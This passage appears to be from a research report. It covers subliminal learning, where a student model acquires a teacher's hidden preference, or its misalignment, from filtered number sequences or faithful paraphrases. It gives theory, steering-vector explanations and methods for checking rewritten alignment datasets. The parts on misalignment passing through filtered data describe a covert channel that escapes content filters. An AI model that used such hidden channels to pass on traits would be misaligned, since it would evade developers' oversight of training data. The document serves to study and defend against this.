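In the best-known version of the experiment, a teacher model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, and student models are trained on them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' students chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often after this training. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, although Cloud's team had removed numbers with negative associations.

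### Why a student moves towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher did, a small training step on the teacher's outputs does not move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs were.

To put this in symbols, let the teacher and student share the starting weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's training move it a small distance to $\theta_0 + \Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives how much each output on the student's training inputs changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. As Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of the proof, one small training step to reduce that difference changes the student's weights by

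$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Multiplying by $\Delta_T$ shows whether the two changes point the same way:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The right side is a square, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if the change to the teacher does not affect its outputs on these inputs. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small step that reduced some loss, the student's step will, to a first approximation, reduce the same loss or leave it unchanged.

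For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output, with $J = (1, 2)$, and the teacher has moved by $(3, -1)$, which raises its output by $3 - 2 = 1$. The student's step is $\eta(1, 2)$. This moves the second weight in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two steps is $\eta(3 - 2) = \eta$, which is still positive.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The student starts from the teacher's original weights, or very close to them.
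- The teacher has moved only slightly from those weights. The original proof assumes a single small training step.
- The student also takes a single small step, and the step reduces the difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first condition matters because, at a shared starting point, both models' outputs depend on their weights in the same way. A student with different weights would have a different matrix in place of one of the two $J$s, so the product would no longer be a square and could be negative.

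The theorem's guarantee covers only the first training step, and real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, used a small image classifier to test what happens over later steps. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs, which stood for no digit, on images of random noise. It then classified 55 percent of real digits correctly on average, where guessing would give 10 percent. On 78 percent of steps, the student's update pointed at least slightly in a direction that improved digit recognition. The average alignment was tiny (a cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction), but when Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each update, accuracy fell to 10 percent, even though the student copied the extra outputs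 just as well.

The theorem does not directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt, because the teacher and student then have the same weights and $\Delta_T$ is zero. The strictest experiment on paraphrasing used teachers of this kind.

### Faithful paraphrases by a teacher that loves dolphins

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a preference can pass through paraphrases whose meaning is fixed in advance. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 1,000 varied sentences unrelated to animals, such as one on how microscopes use lenses. The teacher model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano, then paraphrased them. In its system prompt, the researchers told it that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time, and ended with "Imbue your answers with your love for the animal." In the paraphrasing instruction, they told it to preserve the original intent and included the phrase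 "You are a lens, not a filter".

The teacher wrote 15 or 16 paraphrases of each sentence. GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the team kept only those that scored above 0.95. They also discarded refusals, comments about the task and anything containing a word associated with the animal, such as "ocean", "swim" or "diving" for dolphins. For the dolphin and eagle data, a second judge, GPT-5-mini, rescored 4,000 paraphrases from each set and rejected about 2 percent of those GPT-4o-mini had accepted.

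The student was another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, fine-tuned on 10,000 pairs of a paraphrasing request and its paraphrase. A control student was trained on paraphrases of the same sentences by a neutral teacher, the same model without a system prompt. Each student then answered each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times. The table shows how often the models named the animal in question.

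| Animal | Before fine-tuning | Neutral teacher | Animal-loving teacher | Difference between teachers (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 | 12.3 to 25.9 |
| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 | 5.4 to 16.9 |
| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 | −1.1 to 8.2 |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 | 1.0 to 4.3 |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 | 0.3 to 4.0 |

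The effect was large for dolphins and eagles, small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Teachers with a preference for dogs or flies also had no significant effect in an earlier version of the experiment.

In a second experiment, the source sentences disparaged the animal, as in "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing." Students trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of such sentences still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than students of the neutral teacher. For eagles, the difference was 12.8 points. The neutral teacher's paraphrases did not significantly change either preference, so thousands of mentions of dolphins do not on their own explain the result.

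A few of the hostile sentences became milder when paraphrased. In one, dolphins "competing violently" for mates turned into dolphins "passionately vying" for them. The team found seven such cases among the dolphin paraphrases they checked, or 0.3 percent of those the first judge had accepted, and two among the eagle paraphrases. These cases seem too few to account for a shift of 18 points.

However, people checked only the paraphrases that the second judge had flagged, not a random sample, and the two judges' scores were only moderately correlated (0.46 to 0.62). The first judge also missed clear errors, such as a "cutting line" that became a "crease line". But the neutral teacher made similar errors, so such errors probably don't explain why only one group of students developed a preference for dolphins.

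The word counts show a few small differences in tone. The dolphin lover's paraphrases used "enjoy" eight times and "harmony" six times, while the neutral teacher's used each word once. In the eagle comparison, the eagle lover's paraphrases used "enjoy" nine times and "harmony" ten times, while the neutral teacher's used neither. With thousands of words to compare, some differences will arise by chance. Even if these are real traces of an enthusiastic teacher, they give a student no reason to prefer dolphins to eagles.

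The confidence intervals reflect differences between questions, not between repeated training runs. Students of the neutral teacher named eagles 18.9 percent of the time after training on the unrelated sentences and 13.5 percent after training on the hostile ones. A gap of about five points can therefore arise without an eagle-loving teacher, which makes the results for owls, elephants and wolves hard to interpret. The results for dolphins and eagles are more convincing because they held up with two different sets of sentences.

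The experiment also tested only one small model and a harmless kind of preference. Another team had reported in December 2025 that misaligned behaviour could pass through paraphrases too, but its filter screened out harmful answers without checking each paraphrase against its source. Whether a harmful trait can survive filtering as strict as Gisler's is still unknown.

### A single direction in the model's activations

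Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers teachers with system prompts. A steering vector, like a persona feature, is a pattern that researchers can add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The team calculated one such vector for the teacher and one for the student:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{average of } \big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

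$$v_{\text{student}} = \text{average of } \big[h_{\text{trained}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the original model's activations, $h_{\text{trained}}$ is the student's after fine-tuning, and $x$ is a request from the training data. The first vector captures how the system prompt changes the teacher, and the second captures how fine-tuning changes the student. As the student trained on the teacher's number sequences, its vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's.

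The team then intervened on each vector to test whether it caused the effect:

- They removed the teacher's vector while the teacher, still under its system prompt, wrote the training data. Students then acquired almost none of the trait.
- They added the teacher's vector to a model with no trait prompt. Students trained on that model's numbers acquired the trait.
- They added the student's vector to the original model, which then showed the trait without any fine-tuning.
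- They reset the student's activations along its vector to their original values. This removed more than half of the trait.

They also repeated these tests on paraphrases. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B with a preference for tigers paraphrased the answers in Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and responses, and the student developed the same preference. Again, a single vector carried the effect. This confirms Gisler's result with a different model and data much closer to what developers use for fine-tuning. The filter was weaker in one respect, because it looked for references to tigers but did not score each paraphrase for fidelity.

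On this account, adding a vector that gives a model a preference for tigers affects everything the model writes. Some effects are meaningful, such as mentioning tigers, while others are quirks of that model, such as a slightly higher probability for some unrelated word. A filter can remove the mentions of tigers but leaves the quirks. A student built on the same model can reproduce the quirks by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for tigers.

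The account also helps predict which traits will pass to a student. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between how strongly each animal's vector changed the original model's preference and how strongly a student acquired that preference. Four of the vectors never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. Adding the student's vector did not always reproduce the full effect, so the team does not claim that one vector explains everything.

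The effect also depends on how developers train the student. Most of these experiments used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences stopped passing through number sequences when training updated all of a model's weights. Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. The context of the questions also mattered. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named wolves 50 percent of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but only 13 percent with no system prompt, close to the 9 percent before training.

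These findings suggest that a developer who trains all of a model's weights has less reason to worry. But nobody has yet repeated the strict paraphrasing experiment while training all the weights. Gisler's team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how it works.

### Transfer between different models

Subliminal learning is usually much weaker when the teacher and student come from different model families. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tested every pairing of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model. A Gemma student named owls in 29 percent of its answers after training on number sequences from an owl-loving Gemma, but in only about 2 percent after training on sequences from the other two models. A Qwen student gave malicious answers 45 percent of the time after learning from a malicious Qwen, but less than 1 percent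 after learning from a malicious Llama or Gemma.

Subliminal learning can transmit skills as well as harmless preferences, at least within a model family. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student's accuracy at counting letters rose to 59.8 percent after it trained on text by a Qwen teacher that had learned the skill. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent after training on the skilled teacher's text and 9.3 percent after training on an ordinary teacher's.

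Other experiments did find transfer between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student never named cats in 1,000 answers before training. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, it named them in a few percent of its answers. A Qwen student trained on the same sequences named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer between small models with different starting weights, sizes and architectures. Transfer therefore does not strictly require the same starting weights. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only models that share them.

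Natural language may carry traits between model families more readily than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites two studies that suggest this. But Gisler and colleagues note that in one of them, the filtered text still contained associations with the trait, so the students may have learned the trait from the text's meaning. Their own experiment did not test transfer between different models.

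### Whether a trace that no reader can find is content

A paraphrase of a sentence about microscopes does not entail, presuppose or implicate anything about dolphins. By these linguistic tests for meaning, the trace left by a dolphin-loving rewriting model is not part of the content. The argument for counting it as content is that the student extracts something from the text that later appears as a definite answer to a question. Similarly, an encrypted letter has content for someone with the key, even though it means nothing to most readers.

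The comparison with encryption is weak. An encrypted letter has the same message for everyone who holds the key, but what a student model learns from the paraphrases depends on its own weights and on the training method. The same text might give one model a preference for dolphins and leave another unchanged. The hostile sentences make it even less plausible that the trace is part of the content, because a sentence calling dolphins ugly would then also have to recommend them.

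The trace is more accurately described as a property of a text and a particular student model together, so the same faithful rewriting can be learner-level neutral for one student and not for another.

The trace is also not completely hidden, since a model can measure it. Liu and colleagues define a "preference gap", which in its simplest form compares how probable a model finds a response $r$ under the two prompts:

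$$G(r) = \log P(r \mid \text{trait prompt}) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

The gap, averaged over the teacher's own responses, is positive whenever the trait prompt changes the teacher's probabilities at all. For number sequences from a Qwen model prompted to love owls, it averaged 0.006 per token, so a typical token was about 0.6 percent more probable under the owl prompt. More than a quarter of the sequences had a negative gap, so a single sequence is almost no evidence of the trait, but the bias is measurable across 40,000 of them. This method works only for someone who already suspects that the trait is a love of owls and can write the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) instead examined the weights of trained students and could identify the hidden trait in nearly every case.

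### What a different or unprompted rewriter rules out

Choosing a rewriter from a different model family than the student greatly weakens the best-documented route for subliminal learning but doesn't eliminate it, since there is evidence of weak transfer between families. Developers also need to know which base model the rewriter and student each derive from, because two products with different names may share one. Any student can still learn the rewriter's visible habits, such as a frequently used opening phrase, even if the two models come from different families.

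In the warmth experiments, GPT-4o rewrote the training data and was also one of the models trained on it, yet it mostly lost less accuracy than Qwen-32b and Mistral-Small. If subliminal learning were the main cause of the losses, we would expect GPT-4o to lose more. This is weak evidence, however, because the models' training settings differed.

Omitting the rewriter's system prompt removes only the traits that the prompt would add. The rewriter keeps the traits it acquired in its own training, and a teacher model fine-tuned to have a preference can pass it on without any prompt.

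A stylistic rewriter also needs an instruction, and a request for a style may act much like a trait prompt. Blank and colleagues told one teacher to love haiku and had it write only numbers. When asked to describe a river, its student later answered in three short lines of verse. A developer who asks a copy of the student model to rewrite answers warmly might therefore pass on whatever else the word "warmly" changes in that model's activations, even if each rewritten answer is faithful.

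Gisler's neutral teacher came close to the ideal case because it had the same weights as the student and was instructed only to paraphrase. Its students still named eagles 5.3 points more often and elephants 2.8 points more often than before training, both statistically significant increases. The experiment included no students trained on paraphrases by people or by another model, so the sentences themselves or the fine-tuning, rather than the teacher, may have caused the increases.

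## How content preservation in an alignment dataset can be checked

A developer can check a rewritten dataset by scoring each text against its original, by asking people what the two versions convey, or by training models on both and comparing the results. Automatic scoring is the cheapest and most common method. But most automatic scores depend on wording as well as content, so a text can score lower because of the style change the developer requested.

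### Word overlap and embedding similarity

The oldest measures count shared words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, compares sequences of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the rewrite's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the original, and $B$ is a penalty for rewrites that are too short. Suppose the original is "The patient must take the tablets". The rewrite "The patient may take the tablets" turns an order into a permission, yet five of its six words match the original. "It is necessary for the patient to take the tablets" keeps the order, but only five of its ten words match. *LexFlip* (2026) describes the same problem in French legal texts, where replacing "doit" (must) with "peut" (may) turns a duty into a discretion and changes nothing else in the sentence.

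Embedding measures can recognise synonyms. They usually calculate the cosine of the angle between the two texts' embeddings, $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity has a maximum of 1, but two texts on the same topic can score close to that even if they contradict each other. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) took 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each, for example by replacing Paris with Madrid as the capital of France. The average cosine similarity between the correct and altered answers was 0.91.

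Developers still rely on this measure. *Wnuan* (2026) describes a pipeline for fine-tuning a model on a company's internal knowledge. It accepts a rewritten answer if the format is correct and the cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.8. Cosines from different embedding models aren't directly comparable, but a threshold of 0.8 probably lets many changed facts through.

### Entailment, single claims and questions

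An entailment model takes two texts and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. Running it in both directions checks whether the original entails the rewrite, which means no claims were added, and whether the rewrite entails the original, which means none were lost. The shortened trial report that left out the headaches passes the first test and fails the second.

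Entailment models often give low scores to faithful rewrites that differ in length from the original. Hoche and colleagues compared pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." and found an average entailment score of only 0.29.

Entailment models also miss much of what a text implies. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, trained a model on each of four standard entailment datasets and tested it on stated and implied claims. In one example, Sophie answers a party invitation with "I am too tired", which implies that she would prefer not to go. All four models recognised more than 90 percent of the stated claims, but three recognised only 50 to 53 percent of the implied ones, and the fourth 71 percent. Training on examples of implied claims improved recognition of them, so a developer who wants to check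 implied meaning needs a model trained for it.

Hedges also make it hard to check automatically whether two texts are equivalent. Eikema and colleagues removed hedges before using an entailment model, because the model could misclassify "almost impossible" as a contradiction. They also had a language model judge whether answers were equivalent, and told it to ignore expressions of uncertainty. One example in their prompt treats "I doubt she married Bill Clinton" and "Bill Clinton" as equivalent answers to a question about whom Hillary Clinton married. They wanted to compare the answers apart from the hedges, but a developer who reused the prompt to check a rewriter would miss changes in certainty.

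Splitting a text into single claims makes entailment easier to test and shows where a rewrite went wrong. Let $C(x)$ be the claims in the original $x$ and $C(y)$ those in the rewrite $y$. Then

$$\text{added} = \frac{\text{claims in } C(y) \text{ that } x \text{ does not support}}{\text{all claims in } C(y)}, \qquad \text{lost} = \frac{\text{claims in } C(x) \text{ that } y \text{ does not support}}{\text{all claims in } C(x)}$$

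The result depends on how well the text is split into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) sets three requirements: the source must entail each claim, the claims must together cover everything verifiable in the source, and each claim must keep the meaning it had in context. A splitter that reduces "In adults, the drug probably lowers blood pressure" to "The drug lowers blood pressure" fails the third requirement. If the original's claims lose these qualifiers, the check will miss a rewrite that removes them. *TriQua* (2026) reduces this risk by keeping qualifiers attached to the basic fact.

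Question-answering measures generate questions from one or both texts, answer them using each text, and compare the answers. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) notes that the approach depends on good questions and a good answering system. For example, if a rewrite changes "the drug may lower blood pressure" to "the drug will lower blood pressure", the answer to "What does the drug lower?" stays the same, and the measure would miss the change unless another question was about certainty.

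### Two evaluations against human judgement

Two studies compared these measures with people's ratings of how well rewrites preserved content. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) used existing collections of rewrites and a new test set of 500. For each source sentence, the new set included one rewrite that kept the content but changed the style a lot, and another that changed the style less but contained a deliberate error. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) studied rewrites in English, Hindi and Bengali that reversed the sentiment of a text or removed toxic language.

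The table shows correlations with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. BERTScore matches each token with the most similar token in the other text, BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings, and QuestEval uses question answering. The language model was Llama 3 70B in the first study and GPT-4 in the second.

| Measure | Pauli: existing rewrites | Pauli: new test set | Mukherjee: English sentiment | Mukherjee: English detoxification |
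|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Language model as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

On the existing rewrites, the similarity measures did about as well as the language model. Pauli and colleagues suspect this is because the successful rewrites there happened to stay close to their sources. On the new test set, where faithful rewrites differed most from the source, BLEU tended to favour the unfaithful ones and cosine similarity was useless. A developer who filtered warm answers by similarity would therefore tend to discard the warmest and keep small but harmful edits.

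The new test set is close to the worst case for similarity measures because, by design, the rewrites closest to the source are the ones with errors. In a real dataset, rewrites that change more words may well contain more errors, and similarity would then be somewhat useful.

The language model's 0.82 is encouraging, but it reflects a loose standard of content. In one example, a headline reports that the presidents of China and Brazil had lunch. The supposedly faithful positive version adds that they strengthened important ties, while the version with a deliberate error replaces the Brazilian president with the first lady. A judge that rejects only the version with the first lady agrees with the raters, even though the version it accepts adds a claim that isn't in the headline.

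Mukherjee and colleagues' results are less favourable to language models. GPT-4 did not have the highest ordinary correlation in any of their five combinations of language and task, but it had the highest rank correlation, which considers only the order of the scores, in four. The choice of statistic can therefore decide which measure looks best. Reversing a text's sentiment changes its claims by definition, so these ratings concern what was preserved apart from the sentiment.

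Pauli and colleagues propose a measure that takes account of the requested style. A language model calculates how probable each token of the rewrite is under three instructions: rewrite the source in the target style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The score is

$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \max\big(p_i^{\text{style}},\ p_i^{\text{paraphrase}},\ p_i^{\text{repeat}}\big)$$

A token lowers the score substantially only if it is improbable under all three. In a warm rewrite, "sorry" lowers the score only a little because the style makes it likely, but an unexpected mention of a first lady lowers it a lot. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the measure correlated with human ratings at 0.57 on the new test set. The measure has a weakness for alignment data: if warm writers often give unearned reassurance, reassurance is probable under a request for warmth, so adding it will barely lower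 the score.

### Judges that overlook a changed commitment

Language models are much worse at noticing a small change in certainty when the rest of the text has changed too. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one change in each of 80 short passages, such as "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly". Gemma 4 31B then reworded everything around the altered sentence. Four models, including Gemma, judged the passages both before and after this rewording. The stated standard was that a rewrite must preserve the source's meaning, so they should have rejected both versions. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passages.

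| Judge | Only the planted change | Rest of the passage reworded | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

A stylistic rewriter normally rewords everything, so the middle column is the relevant one for training data. DeepSeek sometimes identified the change and approved it anyway. In one case, it described replacing "often" with "always" as "minor".

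Judges using the checklist in the last column had to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, frequency word and causal claim, as well as scope and the difference between possibility and necessity. They also had to treat a rewrite as unacceptable if it changed the certainty of a claim, "even if the overall topic and gist match". The checklist is an easy improvement, but the experiment doesn't show how many good rewrites judges would reject when using it. The only acceptable texts tested were originals with a changed heading, so a judge that rejected every reworded passage would have scored perfectly. A developer should also test the prompt on faithful full paraphrases.

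### Listing claims with their certainty and source

A fuller check starts by listing each claim in the original and the rewrite, along with how certain it sounds and the evidence given for it. Suppose an answer reads "Two small trials suggest that ginger may reduce nausea. Ask your doctor first if you take blood thinners." A rewriter turns it into "Good news! Ginger can really settle your stomach. If you take blood thinners, have a quick chat with your doctor first."

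| Claim | Original | Warm version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginger reduces nausea | Possible, based on two small trials | Firm, with no source | Certainty raised and source lost |
| People on blood thinners should ask a doctor first | Firm advice | Firm advice | Preserved |
| The user's stomach is upset | Absent | Taken for granted by "settle your stomach" | Added |
| The speaker is pleased for the user | Absent | Expressed by "Good news!" | Added |

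Whether the last row is an error depends on what the developer meant by "warm". The developer should therefore write down what the rewrite may add before the rewriting starts, because otherwise each checker will apply a different standard. The developer might, for example, allow expressions of sympathy but not predictions, praise for the user's opinions or new medical claims.

For the certainty column, comparing two texts works better than scoring each one alone. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found that older classifiers, which score one text at a time, gave nearly everything a high score. They instead showed GPT-5.4 mini both versions as "Text A" and "Text B" and asked which expressed its main finding with more certainty, on a five-point scale. They then repeated the question with the order reversed and counted contradictory answers as a tie. The model's ratings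 correlated at 0.47 with the human annotators' consensus, compared with 0.34 for the average annotator.

By this measure, five models changed the certainty of between 37.5 and 64 percent of single-sentence scientific findings when told only to paraphrase them. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. An answer with several claims needs a separate comparison for each, since a rewriter can strengthen one and weaken another.

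### Asking readers what each version implies

A claim list covers presuppositions and implicatures only if the person making it thinks of them. The second step is therefore to question readers who know nothing about the rewriting. Each reader should see only one version of an answer and be asked the same questions about the speaker: why they gave this answer, how sure they are, whether they approve of what the user plans to do, and whether they would change their mind if the user insisted. The developer then compares the readers' responses to the two versions.

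Each text needs several readers because readers often disagree. In Belem's study, 129 annotators compared unlabelled pairs in random order, and their agreement score was about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging over several readers reduces the noise, but even with 100 readers for each version, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points in the share answering "yes" could still be due to chance. Using that many readers would be excessive for most answers but is reasonable for a stock phrase that appears in thousands of them.

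Refusals contain many such phrases. A rewriter might treat "I can't help with that", "I'd rather not" and "I'm not allowed to" as the same refusal, differing only in politeness. In the table below, the first three rows belong to the claim list, the next three show what blind readers would probably infer, and the last is a guess at what a model might learn.

| | "I can't help with that" | "I'd rather not" | "I'm not allowed to" |
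|---|---|---|---|
| Literal claim | The speaker is unable to help | The speaker prefers not to help | A rule or a person forbids it |
| Certainty | Firm | Firm about the preference, less so about the refusal | Firm |
| Source of the refusal | Not stated | The speaker's own choice | An outside authority |
| Could the speaker do it? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Does the speaker object to it? | Unclear | Yes, at least mildly | Perhaps not |
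| What would change the answer? | More ability, or an easier request | Persuasion | Permission |
| What a model might learn | It lacks the ability | Refusing is a matter of preference | Permission settles the matter |

"Can't" is ambiguous, because people also use it for things they are physically able to do, as in "I can't lie to her". Readers would probably disagree about whether the speaker lacks the ability. If the model could write a phishing email that a user requests, "I can't" is false as a claim about ability but may be true in the other sense. "I'm not allowed to" is true only if a rule exists. A rewriter that swaps these phrases for variety can therefore turn an honest refusal into a false statement about the model.

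The effect on behaviour could be more serious. A model that has learned to treat refusal as a preference may give in to a persistent user, and one that has learned to wait for permission may comply with anybody who claims to work for its developer. Warm refusals are also a risk, because "I wish I could help, but I can't" implies that the speaker would like to carry out the request, which is a bad lesson if the request is for a weapon. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is also kind but implies this less strongly.

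A developer can test these predictions by asking the trained model whether it is able to do the task, whether it would do it if the rules changed, and whether a stranger's claim of authority is enough.

### How many answers to check

A small sample with no errors says little about a large dataset. If a share $r$ of all the answers contain an error, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen answers contain none is $(1 - r)^n$. The upper limit on $r$ at 95 percent confidence is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

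$$(1 - r)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If 50 checks turn up no errors, the error rate $r$ could still be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues compared that number in their warmth study. In a dataset of 3,667 answers, a rate of 5.8 percent would mean up to about 213 answers with altered content. Showing that the error rate is below 1 percent takes 299 checks without an error, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. Even then, up to 36 answers could contain an error.

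If one of the 299 answers turns out to be wrong, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 percent. A developer needs 473 checks to allow for one error and still show an error rate below 1 percent. Developers should fix the number of checks in advance, because someone who keeps checking until the result looks good will be too optimistic about the error rate.

The limit also applies only to the dataset as a whole. Errors may be concentrated in refusals or medical advice, which might make up a small part of the sample. To show an error rate below 1 percent for each of six kinds of request, a developer would need 299 error-free checks of each kind, or 1,794 in total.

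### How a checker's mistakes weaken the result

The calculation so far assumes the checker notices every error. If the checker catches only a share $s$ of them, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is $(1 - sr)^n$, so the upper limit on $r$ must be divided by $s$.

Gemma caught only 16 of 77 planted changes in Kaliutau's reworded passages. If it caught real errors at the same rate, 299 clean verdicts would show only that fewer than 4.8 percent of answers were wrong. Showing that fewer than 1 percent were wrong would require about 1,440 clean verdicts. With the checklist, Gemma caught 61 of 80 changes, and at that rate 392 clean verdicts would be enough.

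A judge can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly rejects 5 percent of faithful rewrites, it will flag about 15 in a sample of 299 even if all of them are faithful. A person can review the flagged rewrites and clear them, but this won't find the errors the judge missed.

When a judge's mistakes are common, a developer can correct the overall rate with a formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend. Let $p$ be the share of rewrites the judge accepts, $q_1$ the chance that it accepts a faithful one, and $q_0$ the chance that it rejects an unfaithful one. The true share of faithful rewrites is then

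$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 92 percent of the rewrites in a dataset. If it accepts 95 percent of faithful rewrites but rejects only 20 percent of unfaithful ones ($q_0$), the estimated share of faithful rewrites is $\theta = 0.12 / 0.15$, or 80 percent. By this estimate, 20 percent of the rewrites are unfaithful, though the judge flagged only 8 percent. With a judge this poor, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in $q_0$. It would be 85 percent if $q_0$ were 25 percent, and 70 percent if $q_0$ were 15 percent.

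$q_0$ and $q_1$ have to be estimated from rewrites that people have also labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge makes the same mistakes on the outputs of different models. The same caution should apply to outputs in different styles. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that hedges and boosters affected the verdicts of all five judges it tested, so a developer should measure a judge's errors separately for warm and cold answers.

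Human labels contain mistakes too. In Wu and colleagues' study of scientific claims, two annotators independently judged 109 of the rewrites and agreed on 79 percent. They marked most rewrites as faithful, so much of that agreement would have arisen by chance, and the agreement score adjusted for chance was only 0.25. Discussing disagreements and writing down the decisions would make the labels more consistent.

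### Training matched models

Comparing texts cannot reveal traces that only a model picks up, so the third step is to train copies of the same model on four versions of the dataset:

- the original answers
- a plain paraphrase, with no change of style
- the target style, such as warm
- an opposite style, such as cold.

The same rewriter should produce all three versions directly from the originals, and should preferably come from a different model family than the student. The plain paraphrase shows what the rewriter changes when it isn't asked for a new style. The opposite style tests whether any strong change of style would have the same effect, as the cold answers did in the warmth study.

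The developer should use the same settings and several random seeds for each version, as in the experiment proposed to distinguish between the explanations of the warmth results. The test questions should cover the behaviour that the rewriting could plausibly affect. For refusals, they should include the questions about ability and permission above.

### Why finding no difference does not show equivalence

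An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if two models were equally good. A small study can easily miss a real difference. Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 questions, and exactly one model is right on about 14 of them. If the warm model's error rate is 3 points higher, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +10 points. The result isn't statistically significant, but it is compatible with the average loss of 7.43 points that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

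An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first sets a margin $m$, the largest difference that would be acceptable. The test then starts from the assumption that the true difference $\Delta$ is at least that large in one direction or the other, and tries to reject both possibilities:

$$\Delta \le -m \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta \ge m$$

Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests. At the usual 5 percent level, the models pass if the entire 90 percent confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies between $-m$ and $m$. In the example with 100 questions, the interval runs from about −3 to +9 points, so the models would fail with a margin of 2 points. The true difference could still be within that margin, but the results from 100 questions are not enough to establish that it is.

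The number of questions needed depends on how often the two models disagree. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, works this out for compressed models, which store their weights less precisely to save memory. Let $p_d$ be the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are truly equal on average, an 80 percent chance of passing requires about

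$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, p_d}{m^2} \approx \frac{8.56\, p_d}{m^2}$$

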